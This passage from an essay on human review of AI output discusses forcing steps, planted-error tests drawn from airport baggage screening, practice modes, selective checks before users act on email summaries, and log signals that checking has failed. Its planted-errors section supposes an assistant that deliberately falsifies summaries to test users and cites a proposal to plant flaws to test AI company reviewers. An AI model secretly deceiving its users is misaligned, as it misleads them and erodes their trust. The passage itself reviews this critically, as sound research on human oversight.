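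Ashktorab and colleagues graded the final answers with six yes-or-no questions. Answers averaged 5.77 when the draft was accurate and 4.34 when it contained a hallucination. They conclude that the steps improved quality overall, but the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.079). None of the steps reliably reduced the harm done by hallucinations.

The steps had little overreliance to reduce. Participants knew that the AI might be wrong and that they should check the document, and they used the draft in only 13% of tasks with a hallucination, compared with 92% of tasks without one. The accurate and hallucinated drafts also answered different questions, and the questions the model got wrong may have been harder for people too, which could explain some of the gap in quality.

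Writing their own answer first did not always stop people from accepting the draft's errors. One participant wrote that they did not have the information, but after seeing the draft, they replaced that answer with the draft's false claim about losing benefits. Others kept the false answer and added the correct one. One reply told an employee to use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, then told them to use a personal card.

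### Questioning the AI's plan

Some AI tools show a plan before they write. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. People reviewed the work with one of two questions, both or neither, then described any problems they found.

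In the main analysis, people who had to identify the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who had to imagine a key step failing missed the most. Those two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from people who were asked no question. Combining the questions did not reliably help either, although people rated the combination as the most helpful.

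The paper's appendix appears to contradict this ranking. It gives the share of correct judgements after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, and the groups rank in the opposite order.

| Question before accepting | Correct judgements, as published | If the labels are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI assume? | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
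| What if a key step failed? | 58% | 42% |

The most likely explanation is that the appendix counts wrong judgements as right ones. Its results for plans with errors are also reversed: people judged these plans least accurately in the main analysis but most accurately in the appendix. If right and wrong are swapped back, the two analyses agree. So the assumptions question is probably the best of the three, but there is only weak evidence that it works better than no question. The percentages also include the two tasks without errors, so they don't measure how often people caught errors.

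### Why effort can miss the error

A required step before accepting a summary can make people work harder without helping them find the mistake. During a 30-second wait, the manager can reread the lease summary, but nothing in it looks wrong. Ticking a box marked "I have checked this" takes even less thought, and Skitka's students followed just as many wrong instructions when the word "Verify" appeared beside the instructions. Reading the whole thread first would reveal the new date but leave little reason to have a summary.

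The assumptions question may work better because people have to look at one part of the plan and work out what the AI took for granted there. For the lease, a similar question would be "Did a later email change this date?", which the manager can answer only by looking at the thread. The assistant could help by opening the thread at the last message that mentions signing, not the first, which gives the old date.

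### Planting errors and giving feedback

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, and people tend to miss rare targets. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how many airports deal with this. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into some X-ray images of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When screeners report a threat, they immediately learn whether it was one of the inserted images. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who miss too many inserted images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

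Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats, but they may catch a smaller share of real ones. Ratings of a sample of 600 images by 51 of the screeners implied that 34% of all planted threats had a visible fault or appeared somewhere implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might look for signs of a fake rather than for weapons.

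Laboratory studies suggest that planted targets make people report more targets, but don't always make them better at telling targets from harmless objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised both catches and false alarms. In the first, by Wolfe and colleagues, people got no better at telling the two apart. Later studies found that newly trained airport screeners and cervical cancer screeners did get better at it. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

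Chen and Howe then ran two experiments in which 4% of the images contained a real target. In one condition, two people checked every image. In the other, one person checked each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the overall share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the extra targets and got feedback only on those.

In both experiments, people probably caught more real targets when they also saw planted ones. In the second, which used blurred discs resembling tumours, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed smaller benefits.

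Giving feedback only on planted or frequent targets is probably important. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people then use those targets to estimate how common targets are. The method therefore works partly by making people overestimate the error rate. That may be worthwhile when people are looking for bombs, but in email it could lead to many needless checks.

### Planted errors in a real inbox

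Planting enough errors to change a reader's expectations would make an email assistant much less accurate. Suppose a person gets 1,250 summaries a year and 50 of them (4%) are seriously wrong. Raising the share to 10% would mean falsifying another 75.

Revealing the planted errors in time would also be hard. A screener has to decide about each bag, so the system can identify the fake before the bag moves on. Someone reading a summary on a phone doesn't have to make a decision like that, so they may tell a colleague the wrong date before the assistant corrects it. Even after a correction, they may still remember the false detail.

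Users who learn that their assistant sometimes deceives them on purpose to test them have good reason to stop trusting it, and they may dismiss a real error as another test. These objections are weaker when testing is part of a reviewer's job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to test how well AI companies, including their human reviewers, catch problems in their AI agents' work. It reports that no comparable test of those reviewers is public.

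A practice mode would avoid most of the harm. The user would open a clearly labelled set of invented threads and judge ten summaries. Three would contain mistakes the product has really made, such as an outdated deadline or a missing condition. After each answer, the assistant would show the passage in the thread that proves the answer right or wrong. The assistant should count false alarms as well as caught mistakes, so that users can't get a perfect score by rejecting every summary.

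Practice scores would overstate everyday catch rates, and any extra caution might wear off as quickly as it did after the bursts of frequent targets. The best time to practise may therefore be just before a long session, such as clearing 80 threads after a holiday. Knowledge of where the assistant tends to fail could last longer than the caution, but researchers would need to test this with summaries.

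### Choosing where to ask for a check

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that in fields where errors have serious consequences, people have limited time to check AI output, however motivated they are. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where the steps are likely to improve the decision substantially. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest using them when the AI is not highly confident. Neither team tested a selective version.

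A model can be confident about an outdated date, so the user's next action is a better guide to when an email assistant should ask for a check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that mistakes by AI agents can be damaging or irreversible, and that people can't reliably catch them by reviewing outputs alone. The assistant could therefore ask the user to check only the dates, amounts and names involved, just before they pay, sign, send something outside the firm or set a reminder.

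In the lease example, the manager would read the summary without interruption. When they clicked "Remind me", they would see the last two sentences in the thread that mention a signing date and would have to choose one. Because the choice depends on the source, this step is harder to click through than a checkbox.

The next example compares three policies for the reader with 1,250 summaries and 50 serious errors a year. Suppose the reader acts on 250 of the summaries in ways that are hard to undo, and 10 of those summaries are wrong. Reading a thread takes three minutes and reveals 80% of errors. Seven of the 10 errors are in three fields, and checking those fields takes 45 seconds and reveals 80% of the errors in them.

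| Policy | Time per year | Errors caught, of 50 | Errors caught before acting, of 10 | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every thread | 62.5 hours | 40 | 8 | 94 |
| Read the thread before acting | 12.5 hours | 8 | 8 | 94 |
| Check three fields before acting | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 5.6 | 33 |

Checking three fields takes 5% as long as reading every thread and catches 70% as many errors before the reader acts. It misses most errors overall, but many of those are in summaries the reader never acts on. If the short check revealed only half the errors in the three fields, it would still take just 54 minutes per error caught. Reading the whole thread before acting catches 2.4 more errors but takes over nine extra hours, or nearly four hours for each additional error. That is too long for routine matters but reasonable for a lease.

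The policy has two obvious gaps. The short check would miss the insurance condition left out of the lease summary, because that condition is not a date, amount or name. The assistant also can't intervene if the manager reads the summary and then phones the agent.

Users could also start responding to frequent prompts out of habit. Over 250 working days, the selective policy produces about one prompt a day, compared with five if every summary had one. Checks in one place might also make people less careful elsewhere. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, people who had to write their own answer first in some tasks used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks without that step, compared with 42% among people in the highlighting group. The difference could be due to chance, but a team should test whether users become less careful when no prompt appears.

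### Signs of failed checking after launch

After launch, a team can check the product's logs to see whether users accept nearly every summary, spend only a second or two on each, or never open the sources. Any of these could mean that users are missing errors, but each also has innocent explanations.

A high acceptance rate may mean the product is good. If 40 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, a reader who catches every error and rejects nothing else accepts 96% of them. Someone who rejects 40 correct summaries and none of the wrong ones also accepts 96%. The acceptance rate is more informative when the team knows the error rate. If users reject only 5 of those 1,000 summaries, they have rejected at most 5 of the 40 wrong ones, or 12.5%. They may have recognised other errors and ignored them, as the mother with the sensors in her apartment sometimes did.

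Very short review times are also ambiguous. A 60-word summary takes about 15 seconds to read, so someone who closes it after two seconds has not read it all. That person may have seen that the thread was unimportant, or attended the meeting and recognised the main point immediately. Longer times don't guarantee better checking either. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, planted targets made people take about 70% longer to report that there was no target, but in the second, planted targets didn't change that time. People probably caught more targets in both experiments.

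Users who never open the sources may be relying on memory, or may have judged that an error would do little harm. Logs can also be incomplete. Ashktorab and colleagues recorded clicks on a copy button, but in 45 of the 142 tasks where people used the AI's text, they did so without clicking the button. Similarly, someone might check a thread on another device, where the log wouldn't record it.

Errors found late are stronger evidence that a check failed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people find defects in AI-generated work during review, after review, or once the work is in use. For email, a team could count how often users change a reminder after accepting it, or report a wrong summary days later. These records would show that some checks had failed, but not how many, because they leave out errors that nobody finds.

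To measure what users miss, the team has to find the wrong summaries itself and then see what users did with them. Volunteers could let auditors compare their summaries with the original threads. If 4% of summaries are seriously wrong, the auditors would need to check about 8,000 to find the roughly 320 errors needed for a reasonably precise catch rate. They could also see whether users open the source more often when a summary is wrong than when it is right. If the two rates are the same, errors aren't prompting users to check.
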